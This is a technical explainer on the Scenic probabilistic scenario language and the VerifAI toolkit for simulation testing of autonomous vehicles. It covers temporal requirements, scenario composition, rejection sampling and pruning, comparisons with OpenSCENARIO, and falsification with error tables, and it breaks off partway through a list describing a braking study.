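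Suppose the car is driving at 13 m/s, 30 m behind a van at 10 m/s. The gap closes at 3 m/s, so a collision is 30/3 = 10 seconds away, and the car keeps following its lane. `Overtake` starts when the gap falls below 20 m, with a collision still almost 7 seconds away. If the van then slows to 8 m/s at a gap of 18 m, the gap closes at 5 m/s and a collision is 3.6 seconds away, so `AvoidCollision` pauses `Overtake`. When `AvoidCollision` finishes, `Overtake` continues from where it stopped, and the car then goes back to following its lane.

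The two thresholds also interact. At closing speeds above 4 m/s, the time to collision falls below 5 seconds before the gap shrinks to 20 m. Collision avoidance then starts first, and a driver meant to overtake slow vehicles may spend the scenario braking behind them. Lowering the time threshold to 2 seconds would raise that closing speed to 10 m/s.

By default the interrupted code resumes, but an `abort` statement in the handler cancels it. `do FollowLaneBehavior() until` followed by a condition is shorthand for an interrupt that aborts, and `for 30 seconds` sets a time limit. When one interruptible behaviour wraps another, the outer interrupts take precedence. An engineer can take `CarefulDriver` from a library and wrap it to add a sudden five-second stop in a chosen area, and the stop will override lane following, overtaking and collision avoidance. A variable that records whether the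 car has already braked keeps it from stopping again as soon as it moves.

### Guards, temporal requirements and monitors

A paused behaviour may resume in a situation that its author did not expect. For example, a car may swerve onto the verge to avoid an accident, leaving its lane-following behaviour with no lane to follow. Scenic handles such cases with guards, which are conditions attached to a behaviour. A precondition must hold when the behaviour starts. A merging behaviour might require that the target lane belongs to the same road and that the car is not already in it. An invariant must hold at the start and every time the behaviour resumes, for instance after each action.

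By default, Scenic rejects a simulation that violates a guard. The program can instead catch the violation and run a recovery routine that steers the car back onto the road. If it rejects every run in which a scripted car leaves its lane, the generated scenarios will include no drivers who swerve and recover, although real traffic does.

Requirements can also refer to the whole run. Scenic 2 could check that a condition always held or eventually held, and Scenic 3 accepts full linear temporal logic, so the engineer can combine the temporal operators freely. These two lines make car A enter the intersection no later than car B:

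```
require carB not in intersection until carA in intersection
require eventually carB in intersection
```

The position of `always` changes what a requirement means. The tutorial's example `(always car.speed < 30) implies (always distance to car > 10)` relates two statements about the entire run. If the car ever reaches 30 m/s, the first statement is false, so the requirement holds whatever the distance. To require the distance only while the car is below 30 m/s, an engineer would write `always ((car.speed < 30) implies (distance to car > 10))`.

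For conditions that involve counting, such as a limit on the time a car spends in an intersection, the engineer can write a Scenic monitor. Scenic's *Statements Reference* gives complex temporal properties that the built-in operators cannot express as the main purpose of monitors. A monitor runs alongside the agents but controls none of them:

```
monitor ClearJunction(car, limit):
    steps = 0
    while True:
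        if car in intersection:
            steps += 1
        require steps <= limit
        wait

require monitor ClearJunction(ego, 100)
```

At 0.1 seconds per step, Scenic rejects any run in which the ego spends more than 10 seconds in the intersection. Without `wait`, the loop would run forever and simulated time would not advance. The last line activates the monitor, a step Scenic 3 requires.

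A monitor can also end a simulation without rejecting it, and so can a statement such as `terminate when (distance to start) >= 50`. If one monitor ends the simulation and a requirement in another fails in the same step, Scenic rejects the simulation. The tutorial describes the same rule for a requirement inside a behaviour, but the published order of events does not support this, because behaviours do not run after a monitor ends the simulation.

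### Combining scenarios

Scenic can also treat an entire scenario as a reusable part. Fremont and colleagues define `ParkedCar`, which places a car at a given distance from the kerb and has a precondition that the road has a shoulder. A larger scenario can then use it twice:

```
scenario Street():
    setup:
        ego = new Car
    compose:
        do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(gap=0.5)
```

The `setup` block creates objects, and the `compose` block says which smaller scenarios run and when. A comma between two scenarios runs them in parallel, so this street has two parked cars as well as the ego, and Scenic keeps all three from overlapping. Two `do` statements on separate lines run one after the other. If each ends with `for 30 seconds`, the second parked car replaces the first after 30 seconds. Fremont and colleagues note that a real program should create each new car outside the ego's view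 so that it doesn't suddenly appear in front of it.

Scenarios can also use interrupts. A scenario in which the ego follows another car can pause while a second scenario has a parked car pull out ahead of both. If the lead car's behaviour cannot handle this, the second scenario can `override` it with a more careful one, and Scenic restores the original behaviour when the second scenario ends.

To choose among scenarios at random, the engineer lists them with weights:

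```
do choose {RedLightRunner: 2, Jaywalker: 1, ParkedCar: 1}
```

Scenic first removes the scenarios whose preconditions fail. When all three are possible, Scenic picks the red-light runner with probability 2/4. On a road without a shoulder, Scenic removes `ParkedCar`, and the probability rises to 2/3. If none is possible, Scenic rejects the simulation. `do shuffle` instead runs all the scenarios in random order.

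Each weight applies only where its scenario can occur, so the mix of events across a city also depends on the map. If half of the ego's roads have no shoulder, parked cars pulling out will make up about an eighth of the events, although the program gives them a quarter of the weight.

### World models and simulators

None of these constructs belongs to a particular simulator. Besides describing the map, a world model supplies the places where objects may legally stand and the actions available to agents, as Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators* explains. The driving library also contains common behaviours such as lane following, and each simulator's own world model implements the library's abstract cars and pedestrians. Scenic comes with the pulling-out car as an example file. The engineer chooses a simulator when she runs it:

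```
scenic examples/driving/badlyParkedCarPullingIn.scenic \
    --2d --simulate --time 200 \
    --model scenic.simulators.newtonian.driving_model
```

This command uses Scenic's built-in simulator, which is meant for debugging and has simple Newtonian physics and a view from above. Replacing the model name with `scenic.simulators.carla.model` runs the same program in CARLA. In both simulators, `--time 200` limits the run to 200 steps.

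The same program can give different results in different simulators because they model tyres and brakes differently. Identical actions then produce different trajectories, so a near miss in one simulator may be a collision in another.

According to Ito and Azumi, Scenic natively reads only OpenDRIVE maps, whereas Autoware and its simulator AWSIM use Lanelet2. Without a conversion, a Scenic program's requirements could not refer to roads and intersections. Ito and Azumi wrote a module that builds lane polygons from the Lanelet2 boundaries and gives Scenic regions for roads, intersections, pavements and crossings, along with the direction of traffic. They could then write ordinary Scenic requirements. They also made Scenic the only program that could advance the clock, so the simulator waited at each step until the scripted agents had chosen their actions.

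### Other scenario languages

Shenoy and colleagues compare Scenic with two of the other languages that describe traffic over time. Paracosm, which Majumdar and others introduced in 2019, uses a reactive, synchronous model, in which the parts of a program respond to one another at shared instants. According to Shenoy and colleagues, it has no probability distributions, no declarative constraints (conditions that a program states without saying how to meet them) and nothing like interrupts. They find the Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL), from the company Foretellix, closer to Scenic. It has similar constructs, but its distributions are optional and its geometric constraints are less high-level. Both judgements date from 2020, and Shenoy and colleagues work with the creators of Scenic, which competes with both languages.

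The main industrial alternative is OpenSCENARIO, a name the standards association ASAM uses for two incompatible languages. The trade outlet eMove360 reported that ASAM had renamed version 1 OpenSCENARIO XML and version 2 OpenSCENARIO DSL, for "domain-specific language". Foretellix helped write both standards, and the DSL succeeds M-SDL.

**OpenSCENARIO XML** describes a scenario as a script, in the form of a storyboard made up of stories, which contain acts, with events and actions inside them (ASAM, 2026). An event starts its actions when its trigger condition becomes true. For the badly parked car, the condition might be that the ego is within 15 m, and the action might be to follow a given trajectory into the lane. The car still reacts to the ego, but at a stated distance and along a stated path. Parameters can replace numbers such as the 15 m, so a test tool can run the same file with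 many values.

**OpenSCENARIO DSL** describes behaviour through constraints. The chapter *7.6 Semantics* of ASAM's standard defines a scenario by the traces it accepts, where a trace is the complete history of the traffic over a stretch of time. The example `two_phases` describes a vehicle that starts from a standstill, reaches 10 km/h, and then drives at between 10 and 15 km/h. The two phases together take 10 to 30 seconds. The operator `serial` joins them, so a trace from *t*<sub>0</sub> to *t*<sub>2</sub> satisfies the scenario only if it can be split at some moment *t*<sub>1</sub> so that the first phase accepts the earlier part and the second accepts the later part.

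The scenario accepts a trace in which the car reaches 20 km/h after 5 seconds, slows to 10 km/h by the ninth second and then drives at 12 km/h until the twentieth, though the scenario's author may have imagined gentle acceleration. With *t*<sub>1</sub> at 9 seconds, the first phase starts at 0 and ends at 10 km/h, and nothing limits the speed in between. According to the standard, the car could even reverse during the first phase. The author has to add a constraint to exclude such traces.

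The DSL's other two operators are `parallel` and `one_of`. `parallel` has eight settings for how its phases may overlap. By default, the phases start together but may end at different times. `one_of` requires at least one of its alternatives to accept the trace. Unlike Scenic's `do choose`, it attaches no probability to the alternatives.

ASAM deliberately does not define how a tool should produce the next moment of a trace. A tool may generate a single trace, generate a representative variety, or choose traces to reach a coverage goal quickly. Each approach is correct as long as the traces satisfy the scenario. As in Scenic, a rejected trace is outside the scenario and does not count as a failed test. The vehicle under test can also cause a rejection, since the test tool does not control it and its actions may lead the traffic into a state that the scenario excludes.

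| Language | How it runs | Probability | Constraints | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | initial scene plus a policy, step by step | every program defines a distribution | hard, soft and temporal requirements | any simulator with a world model |
| Paracosm | reactive and synchronous | none | none | driving |
| M-SDL | constructs similar to Scenic's | optional | yes | driving |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | any method that yields accepted traces | not part of trace acceptance | central to the language | driving |
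| OpenSCENARIO XML | conditions trigger scripted actions | a concrete value for each parameter in a run | trigger conditions only | driving |

### A shared standard or a built-in distribution

Manufacturers, certification agencies and governments are jointly building libraries of test manoeuvres, and ASAM argues that a public, vendor-independent format suits this work. A carmaker could then send the same file to a supplier, a test laboratory and a regulator. ASAM (2026) also intends the DSL for test tracks and for decoding recordings of real driving, and users can write checks and coverage measures in it alongside the scenario. BMW, Bosch, Siemens, Volvo and Tencent helped write both standards. ASAM acknowledges that different simulators will not necessarily produce the same results with the XML format.

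Tool support has also lagged behind the standard. The current XML version, 1.4.0, dates from May 2026. But CARLA's documentation lists OpenSCENARIO 1.0 as the format for its Scenario Runner, and MathWorks describes an exporter that writes versions 1.0 and 1.1. Scenario Simulator v2, the test framework that Ito and Azumi used, reads only version 1.2. The DSL reached version 2.2.0 in March 2026. According to *5 Backward compatibility*, ASAM does not directly support conversion between the two languages and expects software suppliers to provide it. Both standards are in maintenance mode, although ASAM still collects change requests.

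Scenic is also still under development, and its latest release on PyPI is dated 7 May 2026. Ito and Azumi chose it over OpenSCENARIO because it is built around distributions and constraints. Their example, `require[0.8] distance to npc < 15`, requires another vehicle to be within 15 m of the ego in at least 80% of scenes. They also found Scenic easier to read, learn and connect to Python libraries, though they report no comparison involving other users.

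A built-in distribution matters most when an engineer wants to know how often a system fails. A Scenic program sets how often each situation occurs, so the share of failing runs in a given simulator estimates the probability of failure under that distribution. An OpenSCENARIO DSL file specifies only which traces are allowed, so two correct tools could report very different failure rates if one mostly generates easy cases and the other mostly generates hard ones.

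The failure probability is only as accurate as the numbers in the program. An engineer with no data on how close the ego usually is when a parked car pulls out still has to write a distribution such as `Range(10, 20)`, and the failure rate then depends on her guess. A file that gives only the allowed range doesn't specify how likely each distance is. That may be enough for a certifier who wants every listed situation tested at least once and doesn't need to know how often each occurs.

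Ito and Azumi added their Scenic interpreter to Scenario Simulator v2 alongside its existing OpenSCENARIO interpreter, so test teams can test Autoware with both scripted manoeuvres and sampled scenarios in the same framework.

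## How scenes are sampled from a program

The requirements in a Scenic program change the distribution of scenes, so it can differ from what the program's ranges suggest. Requirements also affect how long it takes to sample a scene, and some programs never produce one.

### What distribution a program defines

If a program has no requirements, Scenic runs it and makes a random choice wherever it reaches a distribution, as Scenic's *Scene Generation* describes. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its choices (or probability densities, for continuous values such as positions). For programs with requirements, Fremont and colleagues define the final distribution by discarding every run that violates a requirement and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, which statisticians call conditioning.

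Their example has a single variable:

```
x = Range(0, 1)
require x > 0.5
```

Without the requirement, `x` has a density of 1 between 0 and 1. The requirement removes the runs with `x` up to 0.5, which hold half the total probability. Dividing the remaining density by 0.5 gives a density of 2 between 0.5 and 1, so `x` is uniform over the upper half of its range.

Conditioning on a requirement can also change the distribution of variables that are not part of it. Suppose a program picks a bus or a car with equal probability and puts it at a random place by the kerb. The bus fits in 20% of the places and the car in 80%. A run produces a bus that fits with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and a car that fits with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Only these runs are kept, so 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% of the scenes contain a bus. To get buses in half of the scenes, the engineer would have to make the program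 pick the bus 80% of the time.

Scenic applies the same rule to whole simulations, which affects comparisons between driving systems. Suppose a program requires a crossing car to enter a junction within 20 seconds. A cautious system lets the car through in every run. A more aggressive one makes it stop and miss the deadline in 30 of 100 runs, and Scenic discards those 30, including any near misses in them. The two systems' failure rates then cover different sets of situations, although the program is the same.

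### Rejection sampling

Scenic produces scenes by rejection sampling. It runs the program, checks the requirements, and starts over if any fails. It returns the scene from the first run that passes. This samples from exactly the distribution defined above, because discarding the invalid runs leaves the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged.

On average, the sampler needs 1/*a* attempts per scene, where the acceptance probability *a* is the share of runs that satisfy every requirement. The program for `x` needs two attempts, while the 12 cars with random headings from the background section would need about 10<sup>15</sup>. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried took at most several hundred attempts and produced a scene within a few seconds.

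If no run can satisfy the requirements, rejection sampling never stops. This happens with an obvious contradiction such as `x > 1` in the example, and also with `x == 0.5`, because a continuous variable hits any single value with probability zero. Scenic 2 therefore stops after 2,000 attempts by default and raises an error. In Scenic 3, the method that generates a batch of scenes has no limit unless the engineer sets one.

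An error after 2,000 attempts does not prove that the requirements contradict each other. The chance that all 2,000 attempts fail is (1 − *a*)<sup>2000</sup>, which is about one in 800 if one run in 300 is valid, and about one in seven if one run in 1,000 is valid. Both methods return the number of attempts along with the scenes, so an engineer can estimate *a* from successful calls. For example, fifty scenes from 15,000 attempts suggest that about one run in 300 is valid.

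Rejection takes much more computation when the requirement concerns the whole simulation. Scenic can check whether two cars overlap without starting the simulator, but it may have to simulate the full 20 seconds to determine that a car never reached the junction. If one simulation in ten meets such a requirement, Scenic runs ten simulations on average for each one it accepts.

### What a soft requirement guarantees

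A soft requirement such as `require[0.5] B` should make the condition *B* hold in at least half of the scenes. With probability *p*, here 0.5, Scenic treats the statement as an ordinary requirement, and otherwise it ignores it. Fremont and colleagues say this ensures that *B* holds with probability at least *p*, but whether it does depends on how often the sampler makes this random choice.

Let *q* be the probability that *B* holds anyway, among scenes that meet all the hard requirements. Suppose first that the sampler tosses once for each scene and keeps the result through all its attempts. With probability *p* it enforces *B* and rejects scenes until *B* holds. With probability 1 − *p* it ignores *B*, which then holds with probability *q*. Overall, *B* holds with probability

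*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

which is never below *p*. For *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, it is 0.55.

Now suppose that the sampler tosses again after each rejection. Out of 100 attempts with the same numbers, it enforces *B* in 50. Of these, *B* holds in 5, and the sampler rejects the other 45. In the 50 attempts where it ignores *B*, it accepts everything, and *B* holds in 5. So it accepts 55 scenes, and *B* holds in 10 of them, about 18%. In general, the sampler rejects an attempt with probability *p*(1 − *q*), so the share of accepted scenes in which *B* holds is

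*q* / (1 − *p* + *pq*)

Here the sampler rejects scenes only on attempts in which it enforces *B*, so most accepted scenes come from attempts in which it ignored *B*. The probability that *B* holds in an accepted scene reaches *p* only if *q* is at least *p*/(1 + *p*), which is one third for *p* = 0.5.

| Level *p* | Prior probability *q* | One toss per scene | New toss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
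| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

Scenic's published definition does not guarantee the promised percentage. In the formal rules that Fremont and colleagues give, the toss is a random choice within the run, like the choice of a position, so discarding a run also discards its toss, which leads to the lower figures. Scenic's released software probably tosses once per scene, before it starts rejecting runs, and in that case the promise holds. An engineer who relies on the percentage can check her version with a short program in which *q* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.5. Among 1,000 scenes, *B* should hold in about 550 if the software tosses once per scene, or about 180 if it tosses again on every run.

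Keeping the toss makes sampling slower. In the example, a scene takes 5.5 attempts on average (10 when the sampler enforces *B* and one when it does not), compared with 1.8 when the sampler tosses again before each attempt. If *B* is impossible, a sampler that keeps its toss gets stuck on half the scenes, whereas one that tosses again returns scenes without *B* and gives no warning.

A limit on attempts also weakens the guarantee, because the calls that reach the limit are mostly those that enforce *B*. With *q* = 0.001, *p* = 0.5 and a limit of 2,000, about 14% of the enforcing calls fail. If the engineer ignores the errors and keeps the remaining scenes, *B* holds in about 46% of them.

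### Pruning

In many rejected scenes, Scenic chose a position that no choice of the remaining random values could make valid. Pruning removes such positions before sampling starts. Because a scene's random values cannot decide which statements run, Scenic can represent each quantity as a tree of the expressions it depends on. It searches these trees for certain geometric patterns and replaces the regions in them with smaller ones.

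Fremont and colleagues describe four pruning rules. Each is sound, meaning that it removes only positions that would have led to a rejection, so the distribution of scenes stays the same. In the formulas, erode(*C*, *r*) shrinks the region *C* by a margin *r* on every side, and dilate(*C*, *r*) extends it by *r*.

**Containment** applies when an object's position is uniform in a region *R* and the whole object must lie inside a region *C*, such as the road. Let *r* be a lower bound on the distance from the object's centre to the edge of its bounding box. Scenic replaces *R* with

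*R* ∩ erode(*C*, *r*)

If the centre were outside this smaller region, some part of the object would stick out of *C*. For a car 1.8 m wide, *r* is 0.9 m. On a straight road 7 m wide, the rule removes a 0.9 m strip from each side, or about 26% of the positions. An angled car near the edge may still stick out, and rejection sampling discards those cases.

**Orientation** applies to two objects *X* and *Y* that follow the direction of traffic, at most a distance *M* apart, when the program restricts the angle between their headings. The map must consist of polygons with one traffic direction each. For each polygon *P*, Scenic finds all the polygons *Q*<sub>i</sub> whose direction has a permitted angle to that of *P*, and keeps only

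*P* ∩ dilate(∪*Q*<sub>i</sub>, *M*)

If *X* is in *P*, *Y* must be in one of the *Q*<sub>i</sub> and within *M* of *X*, so *X* must lie within *M* of that polygon. For example, two cars that face each other at most 40 m apart cannot be in the middle of a long one-way street with no other road nearby. The rule also allows for cars that are not exactly parallel to their lane. If each car may deviate from its lane by up to 5 degrees and the program requires an angle between 170 and 190 degrees, Scenic keeps pairs of roads whose directions differ by 160 to 200 degrees.

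**Size** applies in the same setting when Scenic can work out a minimum width for the whole arrangement. In the program for bumper-to-bumper traffic, it gets this from the `offset by` specifiers that place cars beside one another. A polygon too narrow for the arrangement can't hold all of it, so if *X* is in a narrow polygon *P*, *Y* must be in a different one. Scenic leaves the wide polygons alone and restricts each narrow one to

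*P* ∩ dilate(∪*Q*, *M*)

where *Q* runs over all the other polygons. Suppose the arrangement needs 9 m, *M* is 20 m, and a street 6 m wide and 300 m long meets other roads only at its ends. Scenic keeps the first and last 20 m of the street and drops the 260 m between them.

**Reachability** applies when an object must enter a region *R* within a time *T*, for instance because the program requires that a car eventually runs a red light. If the object's speed cannot exceed *S*, Scenic restricts its starting position to

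dilate(*R*, *ST*)

since the object cannot travel further than *ST* in the time available. A car with a top speed of 15 m/s that must enter a junction within 10 seconds has to start within 150 m of it. If the car must also stay on the road, Scenic can measure the distance along the road instead. This excludes a car on a parallel street that is 100 m from the junction in a straight line but 400 m away by road. Reachability pruning can save the most time per rejected scene, because otherwise Scenic would simulate the full 10 seconds before discarding the run.

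The 2019 Scenic paper had only the rules for containment, orientation and size. The later extension to moving agents added reachability. Scenic does not analyse the agents' behaviours themselves, because it has no model of physics.

According to Fremont and colleagues, pruning could reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 3 or more, for example from 300 to about 100. The default heading of `Car` reduces it far more, by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> for the 12 random cars.

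### Searching for a scene instead

A rejection sampler discards an invalid scene and starts over without using any information from it, even if the only problem was one car 10 cm off the road. Fremont and colleagues suggested Markov chain Monte Carlo as an alternative for future work. Methods of this kind generate each sample from the previous one, often by making a small change.

*Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (Babikian, Semeráth and Varró, 2023) treats finding a scene as an optimisation problem. The input is a list of relations between vehicles, such as "A is left of B", "B is far from C" or "A can see C". Each relation gets a distance function that is zero when the relation holds and otherwise measures how far the scene is from satisfying it. If a car is off the road, the function returns its shortest distance to the road. If B should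 be to the left of A but isn't, the function returns the angle by which B misses the sector on A's left. The collision function is the only one that doesn't guide the search in this way, because it returns just 0 or 1.

A genetic algorithm then combines and alters a small population of candidate scenes, keeping the better ones, until every distance function is zero. Babikian and colleagues tried eight configurations. The best one summed the distances for each vehicle separately and used NSGA-II, an algorithm that optimizes several objectives at once. It needed a population of only five scenes.

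They compared this configuration with three ways of writing the same relations in Scenic. One used built-in specifiers such as `ahead of`, another turned the relations into regions to sample from, and the third, a hybrid, used regions for relative positions and `require` for distance and visibility. The maps were a town from CARLA, the ZalaZONE test track in Hungary and a real road network in Budapest. For each map and each number of vehicles from two to four, they generated 10 specifications and ran every method 10 times on each, with a time limit of 10 minutes.

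The search succeeded more often than the Scenic variants on every map and at every size, and its odds of success (successes divided by failures) were at least seven times those of the best variant. With two vehicles, the search solved 26 of the 30 specifications in all 10 runs, while the Scenic variant with built-in specifiers succeeded at most once in 10 runs on 19 of them. With four vehicles, the search succeeded in 56% to 75% of runs, depending on the map, while the Scenic variants almost never succeeded.

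Scenic was much faster than the search on small scenes, often taking 1 to 10 milliseconds. With two vehicles, the version with built-in specifiers was about 141 times as fast as the search, and the hybrid was 13 times as fast. With three vehicles, Scenic was usually no more than 2.7 times as fast. With four, successful searches took a median of 29 seconds on the Budapest map, 60 seconds on the CARLA map and 233 seconds on the test track, which was the largest map and had many unusual road segments.

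The scenes behind these results differed from those for which Fremont and colleagues reported several hundred attempts, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Babikian and colleagues made each specification by generating a random scene, listing every relation that held in it, and asking for a new scene with the same full list. This guaranteed that a solution existed but fixed the relative position and distance of almost every pair of vehicles. A Scenic program usually states a few relations and leaves the rest open.

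The comparison also put Scenic at a disadvantage by not enforcing some relations during sampling. A specifier places a new object relative to an existing one, so specifiers cannot express a cycle. For example, two cars passing each other in opposite lanes are each on the other's left, but specifiers can state only one of these relations. Babikian and colleagues removed as few relations as possible to make each program valid in Scenic, then counted a run as a failure if the resulting scene did not satisfy the removed ones. An engineer could instead write the removed relations as ordinary requirements, so that Scenic keeps sampling until they hold. None of the three variants did this for relative positions. It would probably have helped with two vehicles, but with four the acceptance probability might still have been too low.

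On the test track, with a two-hour limit and 25 runs per size, the search configuration that did best with four vehicles got no further than five. Another configuration reached seven, succeeding in 16% of runs with a median time of 23 minutes. Babikian and colleagues estimate that their 10 relations can be combined in 2<sup>60</sup> ways for three vehicles and 2<sup>420</sup> for seven. In a separate test with four vehicles, success generally fell as they added more types of relation, especially relative positions, but for one configuration it rose again when they added visibility.

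The two methods also produce different kinds of output. A genetic algorithm stops at the first solution it finds, which depends on its starting point and how it alters its candidates. The frequency of its scenes is not tied to a stated distribution. Like traces from OpenSCENARIO DSL, these scenes are therefore better for covering a checklist of traffic patterns than for estimating how often a system fails. Samplers that learn from simulation results, covered in a later section, also give up the fixed distribution to find failures sooner.

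Babikian and colleagues' language can also detect some contradictions before any search begins. Each relation between two vehicles is true, false, unknown or an error. Specifying both that B is to the right of A and that it is not produces an error at once, whereas a rejection sampler would run until it reached its limit. Further rules imply that if G is close to B, then B is close to G and neither is far from the other, so adding "G is far from B" is an error too. Users can add their own rules, for example that a driver can't see a car behind her. An error proves that no valid scene exists, but a specification without errors may still be impossible to satisfy, for instance because no road on the map is wide enough.

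## VerifAI: from scenario program to scored simulation

VerifAI turns a sampled scene into a test by having a simulator run it and a program score the result. It can take scenes from a Scenic program or a plain list of ranges, and in both cases it searches over the properties of the scene instead of its pixels.

### Semantic features instead of pixels

A semantic feature space is the set of all combinations of values for a chosen list of scene parameters, such as the position of a car or the brightness of the picture. In their braking study, Dreossi and colleagues used pictures of one car on a desert road and varied the car's lateral position, its distance from the camera and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each picture is then a point in a cube, though it has 1.8 million coordinates in pixel space. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left, close by and in dim light, and at (1, 1,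 1) it is on the right, far away and in bright light.

With three features and ten values for each, there are only 1,000 pictures, so a computer can test them all. Each feature also describes a property of the scene. If a search changes a car's colour from silver to orange, the scene is still possible and the correct label is still "car". Changing scattered pixels may fool the network just as well, but the result may not show anything that could happen in front of a camera.

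The renderer is the function *g* from the background section and connects the two spaces, so a search over scene parameters *s* tests the combined function *f*(*g*(*s*)), where *f* is the network. But *g* can produce only a tiny share of all road images. Sampling more points in the desert cube will never reveal that a network fails on wet tarmac, because no feature makes the road wet.

One of VerifAI's first case studies shows how much the search depends on which features can vary. A simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car changed lane when the estimate fell below 15 m. Dreossi and colleagues report that VerifAI found a scene in which the broken-down vehicle was orange. The network detected it instead of the cones, so the car changed lane too early and crashed. If the vehicle's colour had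 been fixed at silver, the search could not have found this failure.

The ranges also limit which failures a search can find. In the version of this test in *Basic Usage*, a page of VerifAI's documentation, the three colour components run from 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.75 and 0 to 0.5. If these are red, green and blue, as is usual, the range centres on an orange-brown and excludes white, silver and blue. A search over it can reveal trouble with orange vehicles but not with white ones.

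Features can also describe the system under test. The cones example varies the car's cruising speed and reaction time. In another case study, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, then varied the pole's mass and length and the starting position and tilt. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. Their paper describes the sampling as guided by earlier results in one place and as random in another, so 3.8% may not be the failure rate over the whole feature space.

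### Boxes or a Scenic program

The simpler way to define a feature space is to nest basic building blocks. A `Box` is a set of intervals, a `Categorical` is a finite set of values, a `Struct` groups named parts, and an `Array` repeats a part. This example for four cars, adapted from VerifAI's reference for these blocks, gives positions in metres to the right of the camera and ahead of it:

```
car = Struct({
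    'position': Box((-10, 10), (20, 40)),
    'heading': Box((0, 6.28))
})
space = FeatureSpace({
    'weather': Feature(DiscreteBox((0, 12))),
    'traffic': Feature(Array(car, [4]))
})
```

Each point in this space consists of 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 numbers. Replacing the last feature with `Feature(car, lengthDomain=DiscreteBox((1, 10)))` gives a list of one to ten cars.

The boxes vary every number independently, so they allow cars that overlap or stand sideways across the road. A Scenic program avoids this with a few lines, here for the CARLA simulator and without the line that names the road map:

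```
model scenic.simulators.carla.model
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainNoon')
ego = new Car
for i in range(4):
    new Car on visible road
```

Now the cars follow the road and keep clear of each other, but their number is fixed, as in any basic Scenic scene.

VerifAI converts each Scenic scene into the same kind of point as before, so the later stages work the same way for both kinds of feature space. According to VerifAI's *Search Techniques*, the point has one part for the objects, named `object0`, `object1` and so on, and one for global parameters such as the weather. By default, a Scenic program's own sampler picks the scenes at random. VerifAI's other samplers can take over some of the choices, as the next section explains.

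### One test from start to finish

Suppose the sampler picks an orange vehicle, a cruising speed of 14 and a reaction time of 0.85 for a test of the cones scenario. VerifAI sends these values through a network socket (a channel between two running programs) to a client on the simulator's side. The client builds the scene, runs it for about 16 simulated seconds and sends back the trajectory. The property monitor turns the trajectory into a score, VerifAI stores the result, and the sampler picks the next test.

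| Stage | The engineer supplies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature space | boxes and sets, or a Scenic program | the range of possible tests |
| Sampling | a choice of sampler | one value for every feature |
| Simulation | the system's code, the simulator and a client | a trajectory |
| Scoring | a temporal-logic formula or a Python function | a score, often called rho |
| Recording | a limit on runs or time, and a failure threshold | a table of counterexamples |

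To connect a new simulator, an engineer writes one method, `simulate(sample)`, which takes the sampled values and returns whatever the monitor needs. If a Scenic program controls moving agents, VerifAI runs the simulation through Scenic's own interface instead, and the engineer doesn't have to write a client.

The monitor needs the most care because a mistake in it raises no error message. *Basic Usage* gives a short example with moving objects. The ego starts at the origin and travels north at 5 to 15 m/s. Another object starts 5 m to its east and moves 10 m/s west and 10 m/s north. The run ends after two seconds, and the monitor requires the final distance to exceed 1 m.

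By then the other object is 15 m west of the ego's path, so every run passes. Yet if the ego travels at 10 m/s, both objects are at the same point after half a second. The example illustrates the syntax, but a real specification could easily contain the same flaw. A monitor that returned the smallest distance between the objects during the run, minus 1 m, would fail every run with an ego speed between about 8 and 12 m/s, or about 40% of runs.

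VerifAI counts a test as a violation when its score falls below a threshold, which *Basic Usage* sets to 0.5. This suits a monitor that returns true or false, which Python treats as 1 or 0. If the monitor returns a robustness value in metres, a threshold of 0.5 would also count runs that satisfied the property by less than half a metre as violations, so the engineer should set it to 0.

A run doesn't always need a specification. Dreossi and colleagues also wrote a Scenic program based on a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car that was going straight. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. They sampled variations of the starting positions to study how early a warning from a "smart intersection" would have to arrive. In the bundled version of this example, the score is infinity for every run.

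### The error table

VerifAI stores counterexamples in an error table, with one row for each counterexample and one column for each semantic feature. Nested features become separate columns, so a colour takes up three. Here are three invented rows for the cones scenario:

| Cruising speed | Reaction time | Red | Green | Blue | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.6 |
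| 18.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.03 | −1.4 |
| 14.2 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.11 | −0.9 |

The speeds and reaction times are spread out, while the colours are all close to the same orange. A pixel-level counterexample would not give an engineer this clue. For features with a natural order, VerifAI uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the rows vary most and least. For unordered features, such as the type of car, it lists the most common values.

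A pattern in the counterexamples alone can mislead, though. If nine in ten tests were sunny, for example, then nine in ten failures happening in sunshine is no reason to suspect sunshine. The settings in *Basic Usage* discard the tests that passed. To find which features go with failure, an engineer can turn on `save_good_samples`, which makes VerifAI keep a second table of safe runs for comparison.

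The table can also record successes. Dreossi and colleagues negated the specification to study how training settings affect a controller that drives a car up a steep hill, so each "counterexample" was a combination of training algorithm and training length that produced a working controller. More often, users retrain a network with the table, which a later section covers.

### Compositional falsification

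In a closed-loop test, VerifAI simulates the whole system for every sample, including the many runs in which the network's output doesn't affect the outcome. An earlier braking study by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia avoided much of this work through compositional falsification, which first analyses the vehicle without its network, then the network without the vehicle, and tests the complete system only on the suspicious cases.

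The braking study used a five-step method. The vehicle approached a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away, and the property tested was that it never hits the car.

1. Replace the network with a classifier that is always right, and compute which combinations of initial speed and distance end in a collision. The braking system fails in these cases even with perfect vision.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
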